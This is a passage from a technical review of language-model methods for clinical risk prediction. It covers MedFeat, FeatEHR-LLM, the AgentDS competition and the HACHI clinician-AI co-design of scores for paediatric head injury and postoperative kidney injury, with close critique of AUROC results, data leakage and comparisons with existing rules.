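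Classifiers trained on embeddings are also easier to tune. Once the embeddings exist, a researcher can try dozens of penalties in minutes. Fine-tuning takes hours per attempt, so Mao and colleagues kept the default settings of low-rank adaptation, and Hegselmann and colleagues searched for good settings on only some of their tasks. Better fine-tuning settings might have narrowed the gap.

The encoder has to be good. Embeddings of biopsy reports added nothing in the study of 147 men with prostate cancer, though only 11 of them had a recurrence. Most of the encoders in that study were also older. Newer embedding models are trained further on pairs of texts, so that a question and the passage that answers it get similar embeddings. They also accept instructions, so the researchers could put the clinical question before the record, and scores fell when they left it out. BioClinicalBERT, an older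 model trained on clinical notes, averaged 0.705 on the EHRSHOT tasks, well below Qwen3's 0.769.

Fine-tuning can still make sense for a hospital with enough outcomes to learn from. The fine-tuned models in the EHRSHOT study were still improving at 128 patients of each kind, where the experiment stopped. At NYU, with up to 362,259 labelled discharge notes, Lang1 kept improving as the team shifted more of a fixed training budget from pretraining to fine-tuning. The gains shrink as labelled notes are added, however. NYUTron's AUROC for readmission rose by 7.3% between 100 and 1,000 labelled notes, but by only 2.2% between 10,000 and 392,336.

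## MedFeat and AgentDS, two tests of who writes the better features

A language model's medical knowledge can also enter a prediction as a readable feature instead of an embedding. The language model proposes a formula, such as the hours since the last normal blood pressure, and a trained model learns how much weight to give it. SNOW's agents did this with biopsy reports, but most of the systems below start from tables that a hospital already has. MedFeat, one of these systems, raised the scores of trained models on all seven outcomes its developers tried, usually by a little. In the AgentDS competition, the best teams of people using AI tools beat AI agents that worked alone, and some teams reported that the agents' features made their models worse.

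### How MedFeat adds a feature

In *MedFeat*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a loop based on a data scientist's routine of training a model, checking which variables it relies on and trying new ones. They fit a logistic regression or XGBoost model to the raw columns of 60% of the patients and keep 20% for validation and 20% for the final test.

The program then calculates SHAP values for the validation patients. A SHAP value is the amount by which one feature raised or lowered one patient's prediction, and its average size across patients shows how much the model relies on that feature. The program randomly draws two groups of three variables each, giving variables with larger averages a higher chance of being picked. It counts repeated readings of the same vital sign as one variable.

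For each group, the language model (GPT-4o in the main runs) receives a prompt that gives the outcome, the type of classifier and the importance scores. The prompt also lists the features that earlier rounds accepted or rejected, and the kinds of feature this classifier can or can't learn on its own. The language model writes a short Python function that computes a new column. The program runs the function, retrains the classifier and scores it on the validation patients. It keeps the better of the two candidates unless the score has fallen by more than 0.01. After three rounds, it scores the final model once on the test patients.

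A new feature can therefore stay in the model even if it slightly lowers the score, and the lower score becomes the baseline for the next round. Zhang and colleagues allow this margin because validation scores are noisy. For their rarest outcome, death on a general ward within a day, the validation set has only about 59 deaths, so chance can move the AUROC by more than the margin.

### One feature in two kinds of model

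One of the seven tasks was predicting which patients in Oxford's hospitals would go home within a day. For logistic regression, GPT-4o proposed a feature that multiplied the patient's age by the length of stay so far.

Suppose each extra day in hospital lowers the log-odds of going home tomorrow by 0.05 for a 40-year-old and by 0.15 for an 80-year-old. A logistic regression with separate columns for age and days has only one weight for days, so its estimate is a compromise of about −0.10 for everyone. If the product of age and days is added as a third column, the effect of a day becomes b + c × age, where b is the weight for days and c is the weight for the product. Setting b to 0.05 and c to −0.0025 gives −0.05 at age 40 and −0.15 at age 80, which fits both patients.

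Boosted trees gain little from the same column because they can split on age before they split on days. GPT-4o instead proposed a feature for XGBoost that combines the variability of respiratory rate with that of oxygen saturation over recent hours. A patient with hourly respiratory rates of 14, 22, 15, 24, 16 and 23 and a patient with a steady rate of 19 both average 19, but their standard deviations are 4.1 and 0. To find this difference in the raw data, a tree would have to compare six columns, and each split uses only one.

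The language model does not always follow the prompt's advice. In an example run for XGBoost that Zhang and colleagues print, the prompt told it to avoid trivial interactions, but it multiplied age by a neighbourhood deprivation score, and the program kept the result. The code also rescales age using the youngest and oldest patients in the table. If the table held only one patient, as it might at the bedside, the code would divide zero by zero. A clinician would probably approve of the idea behind this feature, so someone also has to read the code.

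### Gains on seven outcomes

The data came from Oxford's hospitals, intensive care patients in Boston and a long-running survey of older Americans. Each score is an AUROC averaged over five random splits of the patients.

| Outcome | Share with it | Logistic regression, raw | With MedFeat | XGBoost, raw | With MedFeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care within 24 hours | 2% | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.756 | 0.779 |
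| Death on a ward within a day | 0.3% | 0.839 | 0.842 | 0.710 | 0.758 |
| Discharge within a day | 20% | 0.695 | 0.714 | 0.710 | 0.713 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20% | 0.576 | 0.598 | 0.587 | 0.594 |
| Heart failure within 30 days | 6% | 0.663 | 0.679 | 0.674 | 0.688 |
| Death within ten years | 10% | 0.750 | 0.755 | 0.683 | 0.702 |
| Cognitive impairment within ten years | 33% | 0.756 | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.754 |

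Logistic regression gained more than XGBoost on four of the seven outcomes. The difference was clearest for discharge, where logistic regression gained 0.019 and XGBoost gained 0.003, as the example of age and days would suggest. For readmission, logistic regression with the new features scored 0.598, above the 0.587 that XGBoost scored on the raw columns. The 0.587 comes from the full results. The paper's text gives 0.576, which is the score for logistic regression on the raw columns.

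The pattern reverses for deaths on the ward, where XGBoost gained 0.048 and logistic regression 0.003. XGBoost had more room to improve because, with its default settings, it did much worse than logistic regression on such a rare outcome. Even with the new features, it stayed well below plain logistic regression.

Much of XGBoost's gain from MedFeat seems to come from its poor starting point. Across the seven outcomes, MedFeat's features raised XGBoost's average AUROC from 0.694 to 0.713. When Zhang and colleagues instead searched 400 combinations of settings, XGBoost reached 0.748 on the raw columns, a gain nearly three times as large. Adding the features to the tuned model raised its AUROC only to 0.753. The features raised the AUROC of a tuned logistic regression from 0.722 to 0.730.

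The paper's main claim is an improvement of more than 10% in F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. This improvement is relative, so it looks large when the starting value is tiny. For deaths on the ward, XGBoost's F1 rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, a 28.6% improvement. At any plausible sensitivity, about nine alarms in 1,000 were correct, up from seven.

Changing the language model made little difference to MedFeat's average AUROC, which stayed between 0.715 and 0.724 with GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6, a much smaller open model. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the four, scored highest. Removing the importance scores, the record of earlier attempts or the advice about the classifier had a larger effect. Each removal lowered the average to about 0.71, close to the 0.707 obtained with the raw columns.

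The formulas also improved predictions in another hospital system. Zhang and colleagues took features that MedFeat generated for the Boston data and added them to XGBoost models for Oxford patients. The AUROC rose in all five runs, by between 0.004 and 0.047. A small hospital could borrow such formulas without exchanging patient data.

### When the useful column is missing

MedFeat's readmission scores are low because its table leaves out relevant patient history. The 17 variables cover demographics, insurance, admission type, time in hospital and three vital signs from the last 12 hours. The table has no diagnoses and no count of earlier visits, so it lacks two of the four items in the LACE index. The language model can recombine the 17 columns, but it cannot work out from them how often a patient has recently been in the emergency department.

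Models given more of the patient record predict readmission much better at the same Boston hospital. In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) gave a logistic regression 266 variables from the first day of intensive care, including diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values, and it scored 0.733. Najafi and colleagues reported 0.743 for their best model in repeated cross-validation. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports 0.696 and gives 0.65 to 0.70 as the usual range. The patients differ between these studies, but the gap between these scores and MedFeat's 0.598 is about ten times the typical gain from MedFeat's features.

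Two earlier systems in which a language model proposes features, OCTree and CAAFE, also scored higher than MedFeat on this task. With XGBoost they reached 0.606 and 0.604, against MedFeat's 0.594, but these differences are within the variation between random splits.

### Writing features from a description of the database

A hospital may not want to send patient records to a language model. *FeatEHR-LLM* (Karami, Atienza and colleagues, 2026) gives the model only the prediction task and each variable's name, unit and summary statistics. The model writes five functions per variable, with instructions to go beyond means, minima and maxima. It then proposes 20 clinical questions that involve several variables and writes five functions for each. Five rounds produce up to 1,375 features for a dataset with 35 variables. The program discards code that doesn't run, and a boosted-tree model picks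 the useful features from the rest.

Karami and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks in four intensive care datasets, including early detection of sepsis, shock and respiratory failure. The baseline was a boosted-tree model that used the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each variable. Adding the generated features raised its AUROC by 0.030 on average and gave the highest score on seven of the eight tasks.

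The best comparison is with tsfresh, a software library that computes hundreds of general-purpose statistics for any series of measurements and contains no medical knowledge. It raised the baseline by 0.021 on average, about two thirds as much. On the PhysioNet 2012 mortality data, the two differed by 0.003 (0.859 against 0.856). Most of the gain came from describing the shape of the series in more detail, and clinical knowledge may explain the rest.

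The study also compares two uses of a language model on the same patients. Trees trained only on the generated features scored 0.858, 0.927 and 0.936 on three of the datasets. When the researchers gave a language model each patient's measurements and asked it for a risk score directly, it scored 0.731, 0.622 and 0.882. *REACT-LLM* found a similar pattern. None of its 15 language models scored above 0.523 for readmission, but they were useful for revising lists of likely causes that an algorithm had picked from the data. A language model may be able to name the right things to measure but not judge how much each one matters in a particular hospital, which is close to what Dawes found in doctors.

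Karami and colleagues warn that readable code can still be wrong, because a language model can invent a plausible threshold or definition. They recommend that clinicians review the features before anyone uses them.

### Agents that decide how to describe a patient

An agent can also redesign the whole description of a patient rather than add columns to a table. Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this for the 15 EHRSHOT tasks on Stanford records in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*. For each task, their program picks 40 varied patients, half of them with the outcome. GPT-5 mini reads the 40 records together and writes a rubric, a set of instructions on what to extract from a record and how. For new cases of high blood pressure, for example, the rubric lists readings from the last 30 days and the previous five months, their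 average and trend, and the standard clinical category. The language model then fills in the rubric for every patient, and a logistic regression predicts the outcome from an embedding of the result, as in the study by Hegselmann and colleagues.

In a second version, the language model writes a separate summary for each patient instead of using a shared rubric, and includes its own reasoning about the risk. In a made-up case, a 72-year-old woman's sodium has fallen from 138 to 131, and she started a thiazide, a common blood pressure drug, 12 days ago. From its medical knowledge, the model adds that the drug's effect on sodium is strongest in the first two weeks, which isn't in her record.

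| Method | Average AUROC, 10 patients with the outcome and 10 without | Average AUROC, all training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with reasoning | 0.701 | 0.772 |
| Shared rubric | 0.649 | 0.763 |
| CLMBR, pretrained on 2.57 million patients | about 0.60 | 0.725 |

Removing the reasoning from the summaries lowered the scores when labels were scarce but made almost no difference with all the data, since the logistic regression could then learn the risks from local patients. The shared rubric is easier to audit and cheaper to run. GPT-5.2 wrote a program that fills it in without further calls to a language model, and this lowered AUPRC by about 0.02 with all the data. A rubric written from the task description alone, without the 40 patients, did worse, which suggests that FeatEHR-LLM gives up some accuracy for privacy.

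Demirel and colleagues used subsets of the patients for some tasks to save money. CLMBR scored 0.725, below the 0.769 that Hegselmann and colleagues measured on the same 15 tasks, so the lead over CLMBR might be smaller on the full benchmark. When all the labels were available, CLMBR remained ahead of the summaries on transfer to intensive care, long stays and readmission, averaging 0.818 against 0.802. These outcomes depend partly on how a hospital works, as in several earlier comparisons.

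Language models can also advise on how far to trust existing features. In Bayesian terms, the usual penalty on a logistic regression's weights is a prior, a belief about the weights before seeing the data, and it pulls every weight towards zero equally. Kothari, Feng and colleagues, in *Bayesian Priors From Large Language Models Make Clinical Prediction Models More Interpretable*, asked a language model to score the clinical relevance of features and built the scores into the prior of a readmission model. One way to do this is to penalise relevant features less, so that modest evidence is enough to give the count of earlier admissions a large weight, while an obscure billing code needs much more evidence to get one.

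Clinicians could give the same scores, but no one can review thousands of features by hand. Kothari and colleagues report high predictive power and a far more interpretable set of features, but their conference abstract gives no figures, so the evidence for this sensible idea is still thin.

### The AgentDS competition

MedFeat and similar methods give the language model a narrow task within a program that people designed. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) examine how well AI manages an entire analysis. They built 17 prediction challenges in six industries, including healthcare, and held a ten-day competition in October 2025. The 29 teams, with 80 participants in total, could use any AI tools and submit up to 100 attempts per challenge.

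After the competition, the organisers ran AI systems on the same challenges without human help. Five language models each wrote one complete program per challenge. Three agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, could run code, inspect the results and try again for ten minutes per challenge.

A team's score on a challenge depends on its rank. The best team gets 1, the worst of n participating teams gets 1/n, and a team that skips the challenge gets 0. The overall score averages the challenge scores within each industry, then averages the six industry scores.

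| Entrant | Overall score | Place among 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best team of people with AI tools | 0.860 | 1 |
| MorphMind (agent) | 0.510 | 9 |
| Claude Code (agent) | 0.458 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (one program) | 0.415 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (one program) | 0.391 | 11 |
| Julius AI (agent) | 0.382 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (one program) | 0.325 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (one program) | 0.216 | 14 |
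| GPT-4o (one program) | 0.183 | 14 |
| Median team | 0.156 | – |

The median team's score is low mainly because most teams skipped most challenges. A team that won both retail banking challenges and ignored the other 15 would have scored 1/6, or 0.167, and finished above the median. Ninth place therefore overstates how well MorphMind did. Its score of 0.510 means that on a typical challenge it ranked near the middle of the teams that entered.

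Other parts of the design favoured the people. The organisers built the synthetic data to reward knowledge of the field. They hid part of the signal in images, documents and linked files, and adjusted the challenges until standard methods on the main table did poorly. The agents had ten minutes and the teams had ten days. Luo and colleagues conclude that people and AI together do better than either alone, but no group in the competition had to work without AI, so the study can't show that the combination does better than people alone. The paper discloses that two of its authors are affiliated with the company that makes MorphMind, the best-scoring agent.

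### The healthcare challenges

The challenges in the healthcare track were to predict readmission, emergency care costs and whether a patient was ready for discharge. For the readmission and discharge challenges, some of the information was in files linked to the main table.

Several participants compared patients' vital signs with normal ranges and built measures of stability, volatility and recovery. These features can distinguish patients whose summary statistics are identical. For example, one patient's heart rate might fall from 120 to 110, 100, 90 and 80, while another's rises through the same values. Their means, standard deviations, minimums and maximums are the same, but the change per reading, −10 or +10, shows which patient is recovering and which is getting worse. Checking whether the latest reading is within the normal range of 60 to 100 also separates them.

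Luo and colleagues argue that such features reflect clinical protocols that nobody could infer from the data. They are probably right, but language models are trained on text that includes those protocols. Demirel and colleagues' rubric for high blood pressure, which GPT-5 mini wrote, contains the same kinds of feature. The teams could also ask an AI tool for ideas, and their reports are the only record of which ideas came from people and which from the tool. Nobody ran the models with and without these features, so it is unknown how much the features contributed to the scores.

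The agents did relatively well in healthcare. MorphMind scored 0.699, its best result in any industry, with 0.750 for readmission and 0.783 for discharge readiness. This implies a score of about 0.56 for emergency costs, where some of the information was in PDF documents. Julius AI scored 0.584, also its best. In the two challenges closest to clinical decision support, an agent that had ten minutes beat roughly three quarters of the teams that entered, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's general finding that agents struggle with specialised knowledge.

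Some participants found that several leading AI models kept proposing complicated features that lowered their validation scores. They got better results by forming their own hypothesis first and asking the agent only to write the code. Others chose a predictive model with a slightly lower validation score because they suspected that the top-scoring one had overfitted. MedFeat's loop would catch most features that lower the validation score, since it tests each one before keeping it. But it picks features with the same validation patients in every round, so it has no protection against overfitting to them.

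### People who choose among a language model's ideas

Li, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning*, tested a different division of labour. A language model proposes 15 features per round, and a separate statistical model predicts how much each would help and how uncertain that prediction is. The program ranks the features by predicted gain plus a bonus for uncertainty, so that it also tries promising features whose benefit is uncertain. It asks a person to choose between the top two only if the plausible ranges of their gains overlap and are wide enough to justify the person's effort.

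The 31 participants, who were machine-learning engineers, researchers and graduate students, built models to predict whether airline passengers were satisfied. The first group thought of the features and had the language model write the code. The second used the full system. In the third, the language model controlled when to request advice. After 40 rounds, the second group had better models than the first (p = 0.011). They also finished sooner and found the task less demanding.

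The result is preliminary because the study had only about ten people per group and a single dataset, and it is weak evidence about clinicians. The participants knew about the passengers mainly from a chart of SHAP values that the researchers gave them. The study also had no group without people, so we can't tell what their choices added. Li and colleagues ran the system with and without advice on 13 standard datasets, but GPT-4o gave the advice in place of a human expert. The advice changed each AUROC by less than 0.01. With XGBoost, it slightly lowered the scores on the diabetes and heart disease datasets.

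### Whether the two sets of results conflict

The results of MedFeat and AgentDS are compatible because the two studies used different baselines. MedFeat tested whether its features improved performance over the same table without them, often using a model with default settings. AgentDS compared its agents with people who had AI tools, ten days and up to 100 attempts. A feature can easily improve on the table alone and still be worse than what a good team would have produced.

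The language models also had different amounts of freedom. In MedFeat, people had already chosen the outcome, prepared the columns, split the patients and fixed the rule for rejecting a feature. The successful AgentDS teams said they also made the strategic decisions while the AI wrote code, but they made them day by day, whereas MedFeat's developers made them once.

Newer models helped much more in AgentDS, where the tasks are open-ended, than in MedFeat. GPT-4o did as well as GPT-5.4 in MedFeat, but in AgentDS it scored 0.183 against 0.415 for GPT-5.5. Stronger models have come out since Luo and colleagues ran their tests, so the gap between agents and the best teams may already be smaller, and a longer time limit would probably narrow it further. Better models are less likely to raise MedFeat's scores, because its tables lack much of the information that predicts the outcome. In the readmission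 task, adding a column for earlier admissions would probably raise scores more than using a better language model, but someone has to notice that the column is missing and find it elsewhere in the record, as the Stanford oncologists did. Neither MedFeat nor AgentDS compared its features with ones that clinicians had designed for the same patients.

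## HACHI, in which clinicians direct an AI agent that builds risk scores

HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments) stops after each complete model so that a clinical team can inspect it and change how the AI agent builds the next one. MedFeat's loop, by contrast, keeps or drops a feature according to its validation score and doesn't need a clinician to look at the model along the way. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) built HACHI, and Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*.

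The team built one score for brain injury in children and another for kidney injury after surgery, and both ranked patients better than the existing scores the team tested. The clinicians' reviews improved accuracy considerably in two places. Elsewhere they left the AUROC about the same or lowered it, because they removed information that the score would not have in real use.

### How the agent writes and replaces questions

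A HACHI score is a logistic regression on the answers to a small, fixed number of yes/no questions about a patient's notes, such as whether they mention altered mental status. A language model answers the questions for every patient in the training data. The finished score contains only the questions and their weights, so a clinician could answer the questions at the bedside without a language model.

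The agent starts by reading each note and listing short phrases that describe the patient. A program fits a logistic regression to these phrases to find which ones predict the outcome. The language model then writes the first set of questions, using the most predictive phrases and its own medical knowledge. It answers these questions for each note, and the program fits the weights.

After that, the agent tries to replace the questions one at a time. In a five-question score, it removes one question and fits the phrases again alongside the other four to find what those four fail to explain. Suppose "staggering", "unsteady" and "off balance" still predict injury among children whose other four answers are the same. The language model might then propose a single question about whether the child walks normally. It proposes and answers several candidate questions, and the program fits a separate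 score with each one. If the best candidate gives a higher AUROC on the validation patients than the old question did, it replaces the old question. The agent made ten of these attempts per round, so it tried to replace each question twice in a five-question score and once in a ten-question score.

This search doesn't require a list of every possible feature in advance. Smoking alone could prompt questions about current smoking, past smoking or attempts to quit, and answering hundreds of such variants for every patient would be expensive.

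HACHI's search is a simplified version of BC-LLM, an automatic method that Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*. BC-LLM uses half of the training data to propose a new question and the other half to judge it. If the new question makes the outcomes in the second half only half as probable as the old question does, BC-LLM still accepts it half of the time. It produces a collection of plausible scores, and a question that appears in most of them is probably important. HACHI keeps only the single best score, which makes it two to three times as fast, so clinicians get their next results sooner.

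BC-LLM suggests what the search can do without clinicians between rounds. In a test with simulated outcomes that depended on five known facts, such as whether the patient smoked, BC-LLM needed 400 notes to predict as well as a model that had the right questions from the start. The gain was smaller on real data, where four questions from the notes raised the AUROC of a hospital's readmission model for heart failure patients from 0.60 to 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.70). Four clinicians rated these questions 2.5 out of 3 for relevance on average, compared with 2.1 or less for the other methods' features.

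### What the clinical team can change

Between rounds, the team meets to review a web page that shows the questions, the language model's answers for each note, the score's performance on test patients, and the patients it got wrong. The team can then rewrite the agent's instructions, change which patients are in the data, or change the program's rule for accepting a question. The data scientists turn the clinicians' comments into new instructions or code.

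Feng and colleagues argue that a team can't write good enough instructions at the outset because it doesn't know exactly what it wants until it has seen a model that falls short. They also published a checklist of common faults, grouped into data, questions, outcome, and training and evaluation.

### Four rounds on children with head injuries

A CT scan can reveal bleeding in a child's brain, but the radiation can cause cancer later in life, so emergency departments try to scan only the children who need it. The most widely used aid for this decision is the PECARN rule, which considers factors such as loss of consciousness, altered mental status and a severe accident. The UCSF team of a paediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists set out to build a five-question score from 400 visits with a diagnosis of traumatic brain injury and 400 without. The visits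 took place between 2014 and 2024 at the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of the same children's hospital.

| Round | What the team changed | Questions and their weights | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (default instructions) | Loss of consciousness 2.70, brain bleed 1.74, neurological event 1.58, note mentions a coma score 1.23, seizure-free 1.10 | 0.92, or 0.88 on cleaned data |
| 2 | Removed children with known scan results; questions must describe the patient | Loss of consciousness 3.46, normal coma score and aged two or over 1.50, convulsions 1.04, altered mental status 0.82, normal cranial nerves −0.65 | 0.90 |
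| 3 | Weights must have the expected sign | Loss of consciousness 4.34, earlier mild brain injury 1.41, swelling at the back of the head 1.21, vision changes 1.07, intact memory −0.53 | 0.90 |
| 4 | The two campuses count equally | Loss of consciousness 1.58, altered mental status 0.73, headache 0.25, normal gait −0.22, head trauma 0.08 | 0.91 |

The AUROC of 0.92 in round 1 surprised the team, and the question about a brain bleed explained part of it. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from the scan, and the score is supposed to help them decide whether to order that scan. The team had tried to prevent this kind of leakage by using only the history and examination section of the doctors' notes, and only triage and nursing notes timestamped before the scan. But half of the children concerned had come from another emergency department that had already scanned or diagnosed them. For others,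 staff had written the scan result into a note with an earlier timestamp. The team had the agent remove both groups, leaving 304 cases, and the AUROC of the round 1 score fell to 0.88.

The question about the coma score had a different problem. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how alert a patient is, but the agent asked only whether the note mentioned a score. Doctors may record a score more often when they are worried, so the answer could partly reflect their concern. For round 2, the team required every question to ask whether the note mentions the patient *having* something.

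I suspect this only partly worked. The next score included a question about whether the patient had a normal coma score. A yes had a weight of 1.50, which multiplies the predicted odds of a brain injury by about 4.5, even though a normal coma score should lower the risk. The answer can only be yes if someone wrote a coma score down, so the doctor's concern may still have been affecting the result. "Seizure-free" also unexpectedly raised the predicted risk in round 1.

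The clinicians objected to these wrong signs, so the data scientists changed the selection rule. From round 3 on, the program accepted a question only if its weight had the expected sign, which the language model, not the clinicians, determined from its medical knowledge. The AUROC stayed at 0.90.

The team then found that the round 3 score had an AUROC of 0.93 at the Oakland campus but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three quarters of the patients. It is also a trauma centre that receives the more serious cases, and loss of consciousness distinguished injured from uninjured children much better there. The round 3 weight of 4.34 for loss of consciousness multiplies the predicted odds of injury by 77, so a child at Mission Bay who had not passed out would almost always get a low score. For round 4, the team gave the two campuses equal total weight in training. The weight for loss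 of consciousness dropped to 1.58, which multiplies the odds by about five, and the AUROC rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay without falling at Oakland.

An earlier preprint reported an AUROC of 0.80 for Mission Bay instead of 0.86, and both figures are uncertain. The reported error rates imply a test group of about 140 injured and 190 uninjured children. If a quarter of them came from Mission Bay, the AUROC there is based on about 80 children and has a standard error of around 0.05. As far as the paper indicates, the team also used the same evaluation data to find the gap and to measure the improvement, which tends to make a correction look better than it is.

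On the final score, a child with a known head injury who passed out, has a headache and walks normally gets 1.58 + 0.25 + 0.08 − 0.22 = 1.69. A child with the same injury who also walks normally but did not pass out and has no headache gets −0.14. The difference of 1.83 means the first child has about six times the odds of a brain injury.

The "head trauma" question has almost no effect on the risk score, since the answer is yes for 95% of the children and the weight is 0.08. The language model's default instructions were to avoid questions that are nearly always answered yes, but the team kept this one after finding that the remaining 5% included children with a suspected but unwitnessed injury, such as an abandoned child.

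Apart from the one about loss of consciousness, the questions changed a great deal between rounds, but the AUROC hardly changed. Several sets of questions evidently predict about equally well for these children. A clinician can check whether the final five make sense, but they don't necessarily cover the five most important signs of brain injury.

### How much better than PECARN

When the language model extracted PECARN's items from the same notes, the rule had an AUROC of 0.75, well below HACHI's 0.91. Feng and colleagues also compared the two at a sensitivity of about 0.90, where HACHI identified 91% of the injured children and cleared 81% of the others, while PECARN identified 94% and cleared 56%.

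*Validation of Prediction Rules for Computed Tomography Use in Children* describes PECARN's aim as finding children at near zero risk of a clinically important brain injury, so that doctors can safely skip the scan. HACHI predicted a broader outcome, which was any of a list of diagnosis codes for brain injury. In the prospective studies that *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* summarises, PECARN caught 97% to 100% of clinically important injuries and cleared 43% to 62% of the other children.

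Suppose 100 of 10,000 children have a serious injury, about the rate in PECARN's original validation group, and the error rates from the HACHI study apply. HACHI would miss nine injuries and PECARN six, but HACHI would flag about 2,500 fewer children who have no serious injury. Emergency doctors would probably still refuse a rule that misses nine serious injuries in 100. They could lower HACHI's threshold to catch more injuries, then compare its specificity at a sensitivity near 100% with PECARN's specificity.

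Even the specificity at 0.90 is uncertain. Five yes/no questions allow at most 32 different scores, so a small change of threshold can reclassify many children. The 95% confidence interval for HACHI's specificity ran from 0.55 to 0.88, and the upper limit of PECARN's was 0.61.

The other comparison was with features that an expert lists once and never revises. The team used OpenEvidence, a software tool that searches the medical literature, in place of the expert. The language model then answered questions about the listed risk factors, and the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.85. The preprint gave 0.88, which would halve HACHI's lead. HACHI with its default instructions also did better than this list on the cleaned data, with an AUROC of 0.88 before the clinicians had given any feedback.

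### Three rounds on kidney injury after surgery

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors detect it by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally remove from the blood. If anaesthetists know which patients are at high risk, they can avoid drugs that harm the kidneys and watch blood pressure more closely.

An anaesthetist, a data analyst and two data scientists built a ten-question score from the notes that anaesthetists write before an operation. They used notes from 800 general surgery patients who developed kidney injury within a week and 800 who didn't, all treated between January 2016 and March 2024. After the final round, they tested the scores on a separate group of patients from April to December 2024.

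| Score | AUROC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUROC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal index | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| One-time list from OpenEvidence | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The round 1 questions covered reasonable risk factors, such as diabetes and poor kidney function, but none concerned the operation. The default instructions had covered only patient characteristics, and the anaesthetist knew that the type of surgery often matters more. For round 2, the team added surgical risk factors to all the instructions, and the anaesthetist suggested examples such as the length of the operation and whether the patient was coming from intensive care. The new score included questions about whether the operation was minimally invasive (which lowered the risk) or an exploratory laparotomy, in which a surgeon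 opens the abdomen to look for the problem. The AUROC rose by 0.10 in the earlier patients and by 0.16 in the later ones. This improvement has the best support of any in the paper because it is large and held up in the later patients.

By then the anaesthetist was worried that two colleagues might answer the same question differently. One round 2 question was whether the surgery was "high-risk", with no definition of the term. In round 3, each question had to include examples, so this one became a question about major surgery, such as major abdominal surgery or surgery with an expected blood loss of more than 500 mL. Feng and colleagues suggest that the added precision raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73. That gain is only slightly larger than the standard error, which would be about 0.02 even if half of the 1,600 patients had been in the test set. In the later patients, the AUROC fell from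 0.77 to 0.76.

Precise definitions are useful even if they don't improve accuracy, but some of the new ones are still loose. The answer to the question about a fast heart rate is yes for either more than 100 beats per minute or palpitations, which a patient can feel at a normal heart rate. The anaesthetist had also suspected that patients' home medicines would be predictive, and the team told the agent to consider them. None of the final ten questions is specifically about medicines, although taking blood pressure drugs counts towards a yes on the one about high blood pressure.

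The comparison with the Kheterpal index, an 11-item score for general surgery patients, has a weakness similar to that of the PECARN comparison. *Development and validation of an acute kidney injury risk index* (2009), which introduced the index, defined kidney injury as a creatinine rise of at least 2 mg/dL or kidney failure severe enough to need treatment, within 30 days. The UCSF team counted a rise of 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, and about three quarters of its cases were the mildest grade. An index for severe kidney failure can be expected to do worse on mild cases.

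At a sensitivity of 0.92, the final HACHI score had a specificity of 0.31. If 100 of 1,000 surgical patients develop kidney injury, the score would flag 92 of them along with about 620 of the other 900. About 13% of the flagged patients would develop kidney injury, compared with 10% of all patients. The one-time list was slightly worse, with a specificity of 0.27. A hospital would have to accept a much lower sensitivity to make either score useful for deciding who gets extra care.

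### What the clinicians added

Most of the gain in accuracy came from the decisions to include the operation and to give Mission Bay's patients more weight. Including the operation is less impressive than it looks, because it removed a restriction that people had written into the default instructions. Giving Mission Bay's patients more weight required someone to ask whether the score worked equally well at both campuses. The one-time list matched the round 2 score on the earlier patients, which suggests that a literature search could supply much of the same information, but HACHI outperformed the list by about 0.10 on the later patients.

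The other corrections made the scores more valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure and would work on the intended patients. Removing the leak lowered the AUROC by 0.04, but a doctor deciding whether to order a scan would never have had the benefit of that 0.04, because the answer to the brain bleed question would nearly always be no for a child who hasn't been scanned. A doctor who saw a normal finding raise a child's risk would reasonably stop trusting the score, and the sign rule prevents this without changing the AUROC.

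The small rise from 0.88 to 0.90 in the next round is hard to interpret. The agent had built the round 1 score on data that included the leak, so one of its five questions was about brain bleeds and was of little use for the patients in the cleaned data. The unchanged default instructions might have reached 0.90 on clean data, but the paper does not report that run.

An automatic search tends to find leaks because it selects whichever question raises the AUROC most, and a question that reveals the outcome will raise it more than a legitimate one. SNOW's validation agent probably would not have caught this leak either, since it checks whether extracted values match the notes, and the notes did mention a brain bleed. To catch it, someone has to know when in the visit the information becomes available.

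Feng and colleagues say the faults "would have gone undetected in a purely automated pipeline". That is plausible for HACHI's own loop, but they did not test having a second language model review each score. Such a reviewer, given the published checklist and told to check whether each answer would be known before the scan, might well have noticed the brain bleed question. It would have been less likely to know that some notes at this hospital contain results that were not yet available at the time stamped on the note.

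One leak may remain. For children who had a scan, the team left out nursing and triage notes written after it. There was no cut-off for children who weren't scanned, so their notes may cover the entire visit, including the period just before they went home, when staff are likely to record that a child is walking normally. The "normal gait" question could therefore partly identify children whose doctors had already decided against a scan.

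### The missing language-model baseline

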